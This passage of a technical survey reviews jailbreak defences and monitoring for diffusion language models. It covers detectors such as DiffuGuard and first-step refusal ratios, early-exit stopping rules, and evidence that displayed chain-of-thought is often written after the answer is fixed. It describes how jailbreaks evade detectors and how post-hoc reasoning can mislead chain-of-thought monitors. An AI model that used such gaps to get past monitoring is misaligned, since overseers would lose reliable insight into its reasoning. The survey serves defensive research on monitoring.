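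Early rejection is meant to stop a harmful answer before it begins by checking the end-of-sequence probability at the leftmost position in the first pass. Checking positions further right would cause false alarms, because a short harmless reply such as "okay" leaves most of the block as padding. The method was tested on LLaDA-1.5 with 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. False alarms were measured on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

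| Alarm threshold | Speed of refusal | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 times faster | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 19.3 times faster | somewhat more |

A false-alarm rate of 1.6% corresponds to 4 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions. Everyday requests are less ambiguous, so their rate should be lower, but it would still matter on a large service. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a rate of 0.5% would produce about five false alarms for every harmful request.

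Jeung and colleagues illustrate the alarm in later passes with examples of rising probability. The model tends to end its own answer when the probability is high, which is indirect evidence that the alarm works. The average success rate of five ways of eliciting harmful answers fell from 60.2% to 6.8% on LLaDA, from 58.4% to 9.1% on LLaDA-1.5 and from 40.2% to 2.8% on Dream. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed.

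When A2D-trained models answered in full, without early rejection, they refused none of the XSTest questions. They refused more often on 70 long, harmless prompts that look harmful. LLaDA answered 55.7% of these before A2D training and 47.1% after. LLaDA-1.5 rose from 45.7% to 54.3%, and Dream, which already refused most of these prompts, fell from 14.3% to 12.9%. These differences amount to at most six prompts per model, too few to show clearly whether A2D training makes models refuse more harmless prompts.

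A2D requires access to the model's parameters and further training. Operators who can't retrain their model need a signal already present in its computations.

### DiffuGuard: auditing the first block

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, look for such a signal in the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its predictions. Their audit assumes that the defender knows the bare request, without any text that an attacker has added. The software runs the model once on the bare request and once on the full input, and averages the hidden states over all positions in each case. It then calculates how far the two averages, h₁ and h₂, point in different directions:

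safety divergence = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

The result is 0 if they point the same way and grows as they diverge. A high value suggests that the added text has changed how the model treats the request.

If the value exceeds a threshold once the first block is complete, the software masks a random part of the block and has the model fill each masked position with a token other than the original. Li, Nie and colleagues repair only the first block because later blocks tend to be consistent with it. In a separate experiment, they forced the word "Sorry" into the first position at different steps and found that inserting it earlier prevented more harmful answers.

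In tests on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream and MMaDA (which also handles images), the system reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 47.9% to 27.8%. The paper's headline figure of 14.7% applies only when the prompt also contains a reminder to answer safely.

The system also adds randomness to the choice of tokens that the sampler keeps. When only the audit was removed, the success rates of two attacks designed for diffusion models rose from 59.6% to 90.0% and from 51.9% to 98.1% on LLaDA. The rate for ordinary jailbreak prompts was 21.0% with or without the audit. The audit apparently detects tampering with the input rather than harmful content, so it is a poor substitute for a content filter.

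Li, Nie and colleagues report no significant effect on harmless queries, but they show this in a chart without stating a false-alarm rate. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) reports less favourable results from testing DiffuGuard against three types of attack. DiffuGuard lowered the attacks' average success rate on LLaDA, for example from 50.4% to 39.4% on prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On Dream it raised the rate from 21.3% to 43.4%. The two groups' set-ups clearly differed, since one attack that both used succeeded on undefended Dream 99% of the time in the original study and 36% to 47% of the time in the repeat. An operator would therefore need to test DiffuGuard on their own model and settings before relying on it.

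### Adaptive steering and remasking: how long risky tokens stay risky

Lee and colleagues use a simpler detector. After the first block, they average the hidden states of the tokens that the model has committed, meaning fixed for good. They pass the average to a logistic regression, a basic classifier that here has only about 4,000 parameters:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the average, w and b are learned values, and σ converts the result into a probability p between 0 and 1. The alarm threshold is low, at 0.12 for LLaDA and 0.387 for Dream, which favours catching harm over avoiding false alarms. When p exceeds the threshold, the software masks the whole block and 80% of the prompt, and the model starts over. During generation, the system also adjusts the hidden states to push predictions towards a refusal, and it pushes harder when the current draft looks riskier.

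Their data on LLaDA are directly relevant to whether a monitor should wait for flags to persist. They scored each token in the first block by how closely its hidden state matched a direction associated with harmful requests. They then tracked the tokens whose scores were above the normal range at the moment the model committed them.

| Outcome of the jailbreak | Still risky after 32 steps | Still risky after 96 steps |
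|---|---|---|
| Successful | 80% | 72% |
| Failed | 64% | 60% |

Risky tokens stayed risky somewhat more often when the jailbreak succeeded, but most also stayed risky when it failed, so persistence alone is a poor way to tell the two cases apart. A rule that waited 32 steps would still keep nearly two-thirds of the flags it raised on attempts that produced no harmful answer.

The model had already committed the words in this experiment, so only their risk scores changed as it filled in the surrounding text. The results therefore don't show how often DiffusionGemma would replace a harmful word with a harmless one. A persistence rule might work better where the words do change.

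Harmful signals were weak early in the first block and grew stronger as it filled, which favours late detection but leaves less room for repair. The attack still succeeded 59.3% of the time when the detector ran after 25% of the generation process, and 76% when it ran at the end. Lee and colleagues report running this experiment on Dream, but the refusal rates they give for it are much closer to their LLaDA results.

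Checking every block instead of only the first reduced the success rate from 59.3% to 52.6%, but it raised the extra computing compared with an undefended model from 19.5% to 39.4%. Lee and colleagues check only once because they consider the reduction too small to justify the added computing. An operator mainly worried about harm might decide otherwise, since refusals of harmless XSTest questions stayed at about 15%.

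On LLaDA, the full system halved the average attack success rate on HarmBench, from 50.4% to 24.9%. On Dream, it made little difference (21.3% to 19.3%). Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose slightly on both LLaDA models and fell from 33% to 24% on Dream. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't measure how often the detector alone raised a false alarm.

Both this system and DiffuGuard rewrite a suspicious block instead of ending the answer. An attack can therefore succeed because the detector missed it or because the rewritten text was also harmful. Attacks might succeed less often if an operator used the same detectors only to halt the model.

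### First-step and velocity signals

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, read their signals from the model's predictions, with no training at all. Before a masked model has filled in anything, it already assigns a probability to every word at every position. They add up the probabilities of 36 words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and of 32 words typical of compliance, such as "sure" and "here". The first-step ratio is

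R₀ = total probability of refusal words / total probability of compliance words

If the refusal words have a total probability of 6% and the compliance words 2%, the ratio R₀ is 3. Harmful requests had ratios 5 to 11 times higher than harmless requests did. A high ratio shows that the model is inclined to refuse, so the signal depends on the model recognising the request as harmful. The signal is available before the model writes the first word of its answer.

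Attacks that hide this inclination require signals from later passes. Bach and colleagues picture refusal and compliance as two valleys with a ridge between them. Building on an earlier proof that masked diffusion models minimise a quantity analogous to kinetic energy, they show that moving from one valley to the other takes at least

4δ² / (T · M · G²)

of this energy. Here δ measures how far the predictions start on the refusal side and end on the compliance side, T is the time the crossing takes, M is the largest number of masked positions during it, and G is a limit on how sensitive the balance is to changes in the probabilities. A model that starts out twice as firmly on the side of refusal needs four times as much energy to cross, and a faster crossing also costs more.

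They estimate this movement with two velocity signals:

- **Overall velocity** compares the model's current raw scores for the whole vocabulary with those from the first step, and measures how quickly the two drift apart during the first half of generation.
- **Refusal velocity** tracks the balance between refusal words and compliance words, and measures how quickly it changes during the first quarter.

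The table shows how well each signal distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attack columns show the range across three attacks designed for diffusion models.

| Signal | LLaDA, direct requests | LLaDA, attacks | Dream, direct requests | Dream, attacks |
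|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-step ratio | 0.94 | 0.17–0.94 | 0.96 | 0.11–0.96 |
| Overall velocity | 0.43 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.67 | 0.52–0.92 |
| Refusal velocity | 0.30 | 0.28–0.92 | 0.25 | 0.76–0.98 |
| All three combined | 0.83 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.86 | 0.90–0.96 |

No single signal works in every case, and which velocity signal works depends on the model. Combining the signals never scores below 0.83, but it does worse on direct requests than the first-step ratio alone because the velocity signals add noise there. The paper's figures for the ratio are also inconsistent, since another table gives 0.86 for LLaDA and 0.90 for Dream on what appears to be the same comparison.

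A score of 0.11 means that the attacked requests almost always had lower ratios than harmless ones, although Bach and colleagues describe scores far below 0.5 as near chance. A monitor that also flagged unusually low ratios might catch some of these attacks.

The operator can set a limit on false alarms in advance. For a limit of 3%, each of the three signals gets a threshold that only 1% of harmless requests exceed, so together they flag at most 3% of harmless requests. This guarantee holds only if real traffic resembles the harmless requests used to set the thresholds. Limiting false alarms this way also makes the monitor miss more attacks, particularly on LLaDA, where the catch rate also falls when answers are longer than 128 tokens.

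The energy argument proves that a crossing requires some movement, but not that the movement will exceed a threshold based on harmless requests. Difficult harmless answers can also cause fast movement. In the stress tests, every version of an attack that escaped detection also failed to produce harmful content. However, those tests changed one setting at a time in two known attacks, and Bach and colleagues leave attackers who optimise against the detector to future work. The word lists are also a weakness, because the ratio worked less well on Chinese prompts until they derived new lists for that language.

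All these signals assume that the operator runs the sampler, since anyone who controls the denoising process can undermine a model's safeguards.

Applying these signals to DiffusionGemma would take further work. The first-step ratio and both velocity signals use positions that are still masked, and DiffusionGemma has no masked positions. It starts from random words, which might affect its first predictions. The main experiments also filled one token per pass over 128 passes, so refusal velocity had 32 passes to measure a trend and overall velocity had 64. DiffusionGemma finishes a typical block in 12 passes, which would leave three for refusal velocity and six for overall velocity.

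## Can generation end once the answer has settled?

A diffusion language model often predicts its final answer well before the last denoising step. Early exit ends generation once the model's predictions have settled, which saves the remaining steps. Unlike interruption, which halts a model because its text looks harmful, early exit delivers the text to the user. A monitor may then read text the model had little chance to revise, and an answer that has stopped changing is easily mistaken for a correct one.

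### Prophet's stopping rule

*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats early exit as an optimal stopping problem. After every step, the software can stop or run the model again. Another pass takes time and may correct the answer, spoil it or leave it unchanged. Ideally the software would stop when the expected improvement no longer justifies the extra time, but the improvement can't be measured in advance. The paper's method, Prophet, uses the model's confidence as a substitute.

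Prophet watches only the positions that will hold the final answer. In a multiple-choice test this is a single token, in a mathematics problem the few tokens after a separator, and in a programming task the body of the function. At each of these positions, it subtracts the raw score of the second most probable token from that of the most probable one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, the gap is

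g = ln(p₁ / p₂)

Prophet averages the gap over the answer positions and stops when the average reaches a threshold, which falls as generation proceeds.

| Steps completed | Threshold | Equivalent ratio of p₁ to p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 33% | 7.5 | about 1,800 to 1 |
| 33% to 67% | 5.0 | about 150 to 1 |
| 67% or more | 2.5 | about 12 to 1 |

The threshold starts high because early predictions are noisy. Later predictions are more reliable, but stopping then saves fewer steps. Once the threshold is met, the software fills every remaining blank, including any in the reasoning, with the most probable token from the current pass.

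Suppose a model has 60 steps to solve a problem whose answer, 16, takes two tokens. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Step | First digit: top two | Second digit: top two | Average gap | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90%, 5% | 60%, 30% | 1.8 | 7.5 | continue |
| 30 | 99%, 0.5% | 90%, 6% | 4.0 | 5.0 | continue |
| 45 | 99.5%, 0.2% | 80%, 15% | 3.9 | 2.5 | stop |

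Between steps 30 and 45, the model's confidence in the second digit drops and the average gap falls slightly. Prophet stops anyway because the threshold has halved. The average also obscures the small gap at the second digit, which is only 1.7, because the gap at the first digit is 6.2.

### How early do answers settle?

The best-known early-exit result is that up to 99% of MMLU instances can be decoded correctly with half the steps. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the result is for LLaDA-8B generating 128 tokens as a single block. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the result depends heavily on the settings. The table shows how often the correct answer had already appeared as the model's leading prediction.

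| Setting on GSM8K, 256 tokens | By 25% of the steps | By 50% of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident tokens first, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" inserted near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The inserted word marks where the answer goes, which the model would otherwise have to work out in the early steps. Random order gives the highest figures but lowers accuracy. In a separate comparison with 128 tokens, LLaDA solved 63.8% of the GSM8K problems in random order and 71.3% when it first filled the positions it was most confident about. The last row also uses a larger block than the first, so the filling order can't account for the whole difference.

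All these percentages leave out runs that ended with a wrong answer. They also record when the correct answer first became the leading answer, even if another temporarily replaced it later. A monitor therefore can't use them to judge how likely an early answer is to be correct or to remain in place.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Commit Locally, Exit Globally*, measure settling time more strictly. They extract the model's current answer throughout the run and find the earliest point after which it always equals the final one:

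s = the smallest r such that a(q) = a(final) for every q ≥ r

Here r and q are fractions of the run, and a(q) is the answer at point q. If the answers at five evenly spaced checks are 8, 9, 8, 8 and 8, the correct answer, 8, appears at the first check but settles at the third, so s is 0.6. The measure does not depend on whether the final answer is correct. It requires the completed run, so no monitor can compute it during generation.

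On LLaDA-8B, the point by which 90% of runs had settled ranged from 0.04 of the way through generation on short-answer tasks to 0.96 on tasks with long reasoning. For scale, 0.04 is about the third step of a 64-step run, and 0.96 is about the 246th step of a 256-step run.

Lee, Liu and colleagues' late figure differs from the 97.2% for the same model on GSM8K because they generated the text in blocks from left to right. The answer usually comes at the end, and the model doesn't start on the last block until most of the steps have passed. The 24.2% in the table's first row comes from a similar block-by-block setting and fits their result. The apparent early answers therefore depend largely on letting the model work on the whole text at once.

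### Deciding token by token

*Just on Time* (Kohut, Shykula and colleagues, 2026) applies a stopping rule to each token separately, whereas Prophet makes one decision for the whole text. The rule permanently fixes a token when the ratio p₁ / p₂ at its position reaches a threshold, which starts at 90 for Dream and 30 for LLaDA. The threshold falls as nearby positions fill up, because a prediction with more context around it should be more reliable. A blank with eight filled positions on each side has a threshold of 1, which any prediction meets. The rest of the text can still change after a token is fixed.

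They also estimate how often an exit would fix a token that the model would later have replaced. If the ratio is at least τ, the runner-up has at most 1 / (1 + τ) of the probability that the two tokens share. Correctly updated probabilities behave like a fair game, with no tendency to rise or fall on average. The chance that the runner-up's share ever reaches one half is therefore at most

2 / (1 + τ)

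At τ = 90, this is about 2.2% per token, or at most 5.6 reversals in 256 tokens. The calculation assumes that the correct token is one of the two leading candidates and that the model's probabilities are accurate when it fixes the token. A higher threshold reduces the risk of stopping too soon, but it may not help when the model gives a wrong token high probability. In tests on Dream without the adjustment for neighbours, accuracy on GSM8K was 61.9% at a threshold of 10 and 80.7% at both 120 and 150, compared with 81.1% for full decoding.

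### Using the history of a prediction

Both Prophet and Just on Time judge confidence from the current step alone. In *Efficient Diffusion LLMs via Temporal-Spatial Parallel Decoding and Confidence Extrapolation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such rules are unreliable. Using a sample of web text, they grouped predictions that had nearly identical probabilities at one step but different histories. Predictions with unstable histories were several times as likely to change later as those with stable ones. Tokens further to the right also tended to settle later, so a single threshold can't suit every position.

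Their alternative is a small recurrent network that tracks each token's confidence, entropy, recent trend and position in the block, then decides whether to fix the token. A second component forecasts the token's confidence over the next few steps and estimates the forecast's uncertainty, so the software can act when confidence is rising steadily but hasn't yet reached the usual threshold. On GSM8K, with LLaDA-8B and 256 tokens, they report a fivefold speed-up with accuracy essentially unchanged.

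Lee, Liu and colleagues use history without training a network. Their global rule ends the run when the tokens of the current answer have an average probability of at least 0.7 and the answer has stayed the same for at least

max(3, 2 × number of earlier changes)

steps. An answer that has never changed must last three steps, and one that has changed four times must last eight. Meanwhile, a local rule speeds up work inside the block. It immediately fixes confident tokens near the left edge of the unfinished text, while confident tokens further right usually have to receive the same prediction again in the next pass. The global rule saves most of the steps on short answers, whereas the local rule matters more for reasoning and code. On MMLU, the combination reduced LLaDA's average from 64 steps to 4.8 and left accuracy at 64%.

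### Prophet's results in three studies

In the original tests, Prophet had little effect on accuracy in most cases and saved the most steps on short, structured tasks. The largest reduction was on Sudoku puzzles with only 24 tokens and 24 steps, where Dream-7B needed 3.4 times fewer steps and accuracy stayed at 89%. On HumanEval, a programming test, LLaDA-8B needed 1.2 times fewer steps and accuracy stayed at 30.5%.

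Later studies found much larger losses. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the reduction in steps in brackets.

| Study | Model | Full decoding | Prophet | The study's own later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | LLaDA | 77.1% | 77.9% (1.6×) | – |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Dream | 75.3% | 75.2% (1.7×) | – |
| Kohut and colleagues | LLaDA | 74.5% | 64.4% (2.7×) | 73.4% (3.8×) |
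| Kohut and colleagues | Dream | 81.1% | 68.6% (2.8×) | 78.8% (5.5×) |
| Lee, Liu and colleagues | LLaDA | 66% | 38% (1.4×) | 64% (4.1×) |
| Lee, Liu and colleagues | Dream | 85% | 16% (3.4×) | 85% (4.7×) |

The last two rows come from only 100 questions, but losses of 28 and 69 points are far too large to be due to chance. Differences in set-up probably explain part of the disagreement. The original GSM8K tests used a final threshold of 3.5 and blocks of 32 tokens, whereas Kohut and colleagues used 2.5 and let Dream generate all 256 tokens together. Each later study also promoted its own method. Even so, the results suggest that a rule that preserves accuracy in one configuration may stop generation far too early in another, so operators need to test it on their own model, sampler and prompts.

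### DiffusionGemma's adaptive stopping

DiffusionGemma has early exit built in. According to Engels and colleagues, its sampler stops when the token predictions have low entropy and no longer change, typically after 12 to 16 of the 48 available steps.

The rule combines confidence with stability, so it doesn't depend on a single snapshot. Because it applies to the whole block, it works without locating the answer and shouldn't stop while much of the reasoning in that block is still undecided. However, if an answer and its reasoning fall in different blocks, the software finishes the earlier block before starting the later one.

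When DiffusionGemma counted square numbers, it first guessed 9 and later corrected this to 8. A loose stopping rule that checked only the answer could have ended generation at 9. Waiting for the whole block to settle allows time for such corrections, but it doesn't help when the model commits to a wrong answer and the surrounding text settles into agreement with it.

### A settled answer can be wrong

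Kohut and colleagues used Dream to compare full decoding with Just on Time, an early-exit method, on 500 GSM8K problems. Accuracy was 83.2% with full decoding and 81.0% with early exit, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They then sorted the early-exit runs into fifths by the number of steps saved.

| Runs, from fewest steps saved to most | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| First fifth | 30% |
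| Second fifth | 29% |
| Third fifth | 19% |
| Fourth fifth | 10% |
| Last fifth | 7% |

Runs that take longer to settle are therefore more likely to be wrong. If an operator sent the slowest two-fifths for review, the reviewer would see about 62% of the errors. The reviewer would miss the rest, since even in the fastest fifth of runs one answer in fourteen was wrong. The number of steps is easy to record and could help an operator choose which answers to check, though nobody has tested this use on DiffusionGemma.

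Some of the errors look convincing. In one problem, a recipe made 32 ounces of sauce with half as many ounces of tomatoes. The early-exit method committed to "× 2" where full decoding wrote "/ 2", and the remaining steps followed consistently to the wrong answer, 64. In another, the method gave the number of silver coins, 40, when the question asked for gold coins, 70. Full decoding made the same kinds of mistake, so early exit didn't create them.

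Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that Prophet has a natural safeguard because wrong answers on GSM8K usually kept changing until the last 20% of the steps. But they measured the last change for wrong answers and the first appearance for correct ones, so their figures don't show that late changes distinguish the two. A correct answer can also appear early, vanish and return late. In their block-by-block setting without the inserted "Answer:", three-quarters of the correct answers first appeared in the second half of the run.

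### Reasoning text filled in at the last moment

When Prophet stops, it may fill in reasoning that the model hadn't yet worked out. Li, Zhou and colleagues show a run on a problem in which a robe needs two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Halfway through, the draft already ended with the correct answer, 3, but the calculation of the white fibre was still blank. Full decoding later filled it with "2 / 2 = 1". If Prophet stopped at the halfway point, it would fill the gap in a single step, with no later pass to check whether the new words were consistent with each other and with the answer.

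This follows directly from how the method works, but nobody has measured how often it produces faulty reasoning. Li, Zhou and colleagues report seeing no significant loss of fluency or grammar. Kohut and colleagues measured the quality of open-ended text and also found no loss, although their method decides token by token and their comparison used different sampling settings. Neither finding rules out faulty reasoning, because fluent text can still contain an incorrect step.

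Two likely risks for chain-of-thought monitoring can be inferred from this mechanism. A monitor might mistake a clash between hastily filled words for a sign of deception. It might also accept a smooth explanation that the model completed only after settling on the answer, even though that reasoning may not have shaped the answer. Operators could reduce both risks by recording which tokens the software filled at the exit and marking them for the monitor. They could also apply the exit rule to both the reasoning and the answer, but this would lose some of the speed-up.

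## Does the displayed reasoning precede the answer?

A chain-of-thought monitor is most useful when the written reasoning helped to produce the answer. If the model reached the answer first and explained it afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning, the explanation may leave out whatever determined the answer. An autoregressive model that reasons before it answers at least writes the reasoning first, but a diffusion model can finalize the last line of a solution while most of the lines above it are still blank. The finished text doesn't show the order in which it was written.

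### Cutting the reasoning short

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a truncation test for autoregressive models. The researchers had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer again. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the full chain, the later sentences probably made no difference.

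The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A second test, which inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, ranked the tasks almost identically. How often the reasoning changed the answer had little to do with whether it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning changed the answer unusually often but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

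The truncation test works because the shortened text was the model's context at some point before it answered, and because the model can't restore the missing part. Neither condition holds inside a diffusion block. Suppose a block holds four sentences of reasoning and an answer. The model probably never had a draft with the first two sentences complete and everything after them still blank. If a researcher blanks out the last two sentences and runs the model again, it will refill them along with the answer. Stopping at an early draft doesn't help, because the draft may already contain the answer, which is what early-exit methods such as Prophet exploit.

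A researcher can still cut a long DiffusionGemma output between two finished blocks, but this can't reveal what happened inside the block that contains the answer.

### Autoregressive models also settle early

Autoregressive models may settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning, so diffusion models shouldn't be compared with an ideal in which reasoning always comes first. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small autoregressive models to predict the final yes-or-no answer from activations recorded just before the reasoning began. Most probes scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. The exception was on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most, with scores of 0.69 to 0.88. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and the models then invented false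 premises or drew conclusions that didn't follow.

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, probes could read the final answer from the activations far earlier than a monitor could infer it from the text. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

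A model can have an answer before it starts reasoning and still change it because of the reasoning. In one task, Cox and colleagues asked five models to spot anachronisms in statements about history. The researchers' probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet all five models changed more than half of their correct answers when given misleading reasoning.

### Asking for the answer first

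In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied whether the prompt asked for the answer or the reasoning first. They call a model order-robust if its accuracy stays about the same either way. They compared LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch; Dream, a diffusion model built from an autoregressive one; and Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary autoregressive model. Asking for the answer first lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 2 points for LLaDA, 46 for Dream and 67 for Qwen. The paper also describes these gaps as relative drops, but its other figures fit percentage points better.

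They also built ReasonOrderQA, a benchmark of 1,000 problems. In each problem, the model must find three or four numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and combine them with a given formula. This table shows accuracy for LLaDA with five samplers, and for Qwen.

| Model and order of filling | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, largest gap between top two candidates | 74.7% | 60.0% | 20% |
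| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy first | 60.4% | 54.5% | 10% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68% |

Qwen performs much better when it can reason first, so order robustness isn't the same as good reasoning. Order robustness matters when a format requires the conclusion at the top, as some business reports and data schemas do.

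Yu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the sampler filling in confident predictions first. The model tends to assign lower confidence to a difficult answer than to simple reasoning steps, so the sampler leaves the answer blank until later, wherever it appears in the text. They measured at which of the 256 sampling steps the whole answer had been filled in.

| Formula | Most confident first | Left to right | Accuracy, answer first |
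|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10 | 10 | over 95% |
| X + Y − Z | 13 | 10 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63 | 12 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203 | 13 | 1% |

The sampler clearly delays harder answers, but the evidence that the delay makes them correct is weaker. Accuracy was 1% where the delay was longest. On the third formula, correct answers were complete after about 30 steps on average, compared with 63 for all answers, so wrong answers took longer on average. Delay may give the model time to work out an answer, or it may only be a sign that the question is hard for the model.

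A second cause may be that the positions that are still blank already contribute to the answer. Random filling doesn't delay difficult answers, yet its relative drop was slightly smaller than the confidence-based sampler's. Even when LLaDA had to fill in the answer before the reasoning, it lost 26%, far less than Qwen. LLaDA also gains less from written reasoning than Qwen does, so it has less to lose.

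Yu and colleagues identify two conditions under which order robustness weakens:

- **The answer is about as easy as the reasoning.** On the second formula, the model was roughly as sure of the answer as of the numbers it had to find. It filled in the answer early, and accuracy barely improved after step 20. On the third formula, accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to 35%, because finding the numbers was much easier than multiplying them.
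- **The output is long.** With 64 positions, LLaDA's predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps. With 256 positions, this took 20 to 87 steps, and accuracy improved less afterwards.

Dream's large drop on GSM8K suggests that a diffusion model can inherit a dependence on order from the autoregressive model it was built from. DiffusionGemma was also built from an autoregressive model, so it may not share LLaDA's robustness.

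### Answer-first commitment and backfill

The displayed order can also be reasoning first while the model fixes the answer first. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, kept the usual display order and recorded when each token became permanent. They use the median commit step of the answer, t*, and of the reasoning displayed before it, τ, both as fractions of the run:

g = t* − τ

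A response is answer-first if g is negative. Backfill is the share of reasoning tokens that the model commits after the answer. Suppose the model commits five reasoning tokens at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 of the run, and the answer at 0.4. The median reasoning token commits at 0.6, so g is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the response is answer-first. Three of the five reasoning tokens come after the answer, so backfill is 60%.

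The experiment compared unrestricted decoding, which can fill any blank, with frontier gating, which can fill only blanks within 16 positions of the leftmost blank. The gate forces the model to write most of the reasoning before the answer. All other settings, including the number of steps, were the same. The main GSM8K comparison used LLaDA-8B on 1,069 questions.

| Instruction | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, gated | Answer-first, unrestricted |
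|---|---|---|---|
| State the answer in a set format | 76.9% | 82.5% | 15.9% |
| The same, plus "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% | 24.5% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the model settle on its answer before the reasoning more often, the opposite of what a user would expect. It also increased the benefit of the gate by 3.3 points (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1). In an earlier run on 247 questions, the estimated increase was 7.7 points.

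The gate helped mainly when the answer came before the reasoning. With the format-only instruction, it corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers that came first and 16.4% of the other wrong answers. This doesn't prove that early commitment caused the errors, because the questions where the answer came first may differ from the rest in other ways.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the results depended on the model and the output length. Each cell gives the median backfill without the gate, then the gate's effect on accuracy in percentage points.

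| Model | 256 positions | 512 positions | 1,024 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 80%, +9.3 | 77%, +8.1 | 2%, +0.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 84%, +13.0 | 80%, +6.9 | 6%, +4.9 |
| Dream-7B | 2%, +3.2 | 2%, +2.4 | 1%, +5.3 |

With 512 positions, LLaDA-8B typically committed its answer 23% of the way through the run, and 74% of its responses were answer-first. A monitor reading one of these responses from top to bottom would mostly be reading text that the model wrote after it had fixed its answer.

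Longer outputs nearly eliminated median backfill in both LLaDA models, but with 1,024 positions, 43% of LLaDA-8B's responses still had at least 10% backfill. Dream had little backfill at any length, and its gains probably had other causes. For example, at 1,024 positions, 54 of its unrestricted responses ran to the end of the available space, and all 54 were wrong.

Backfill fixes the context early and also uses up space. LLaDA-8B scored 35.6% with the gate and 512 positions, about the same as the 34.8% it scored without the gate and with 1,024 positions. Making the gate narrower or wider changed when the answer appeared but had no clear effect on accuracy, so a later answer isn't necessarily more accurate. On two sets of programming tasks, where the answer is the whole function, the gate made no measurable difference.

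### Holding back the answer

To test causation more directly, Yeom and colleagues made 640 GSM8K questions multiple-choice. The output had 280 blank positions for reasoning and one for the answer, a letter from A to D. In one condition, they kept the answer position blank until step 140 of 281. In the other, they held back a reasoning token that normally commits at about the same time as the answer.

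| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped more than delaying the reasoning token in all three models. On Dream, it changed 18.0% of all answers from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong. The model received no hint about the correct option, so the extra context must have improved some answers. However, LLaDA-8B chose the same letter before and after writing half of the text on all but 7.2% of the questions.

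Reserving a position for the answer may itself cause early commitment. Dream fixed its answer within the first 1% of the run here but only after 42% on MATH-500, although the tasks also differ. An operator who puts an answer field into the block in advance may therefore get earlier answers than the model would otherwise give. The control matches the two tokens only on timing, so delaying another equally influential token might help just as much.

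Delaying the answer can also reduce accuracy. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) examines masked diffusion models that judge whether a claim is true and justify the verdict. The models usually settled on the verdict early. Forcing them to write the justification first reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because inconsistencies in the justification overrode correct verdicts. Misleading reasoning also overturned correct answers in the anachronism task of Cox and colleagues. Written intermediate steps help with arithmetic, but a model may not need them to identify a false claim.

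The same experiments show that an early verdict can shape its justification and still depend on it. When the researchers forced a wrong verdict, the model wrote a justification for it in 56% of cases. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when they corrupted the justification.

### How both results can hold

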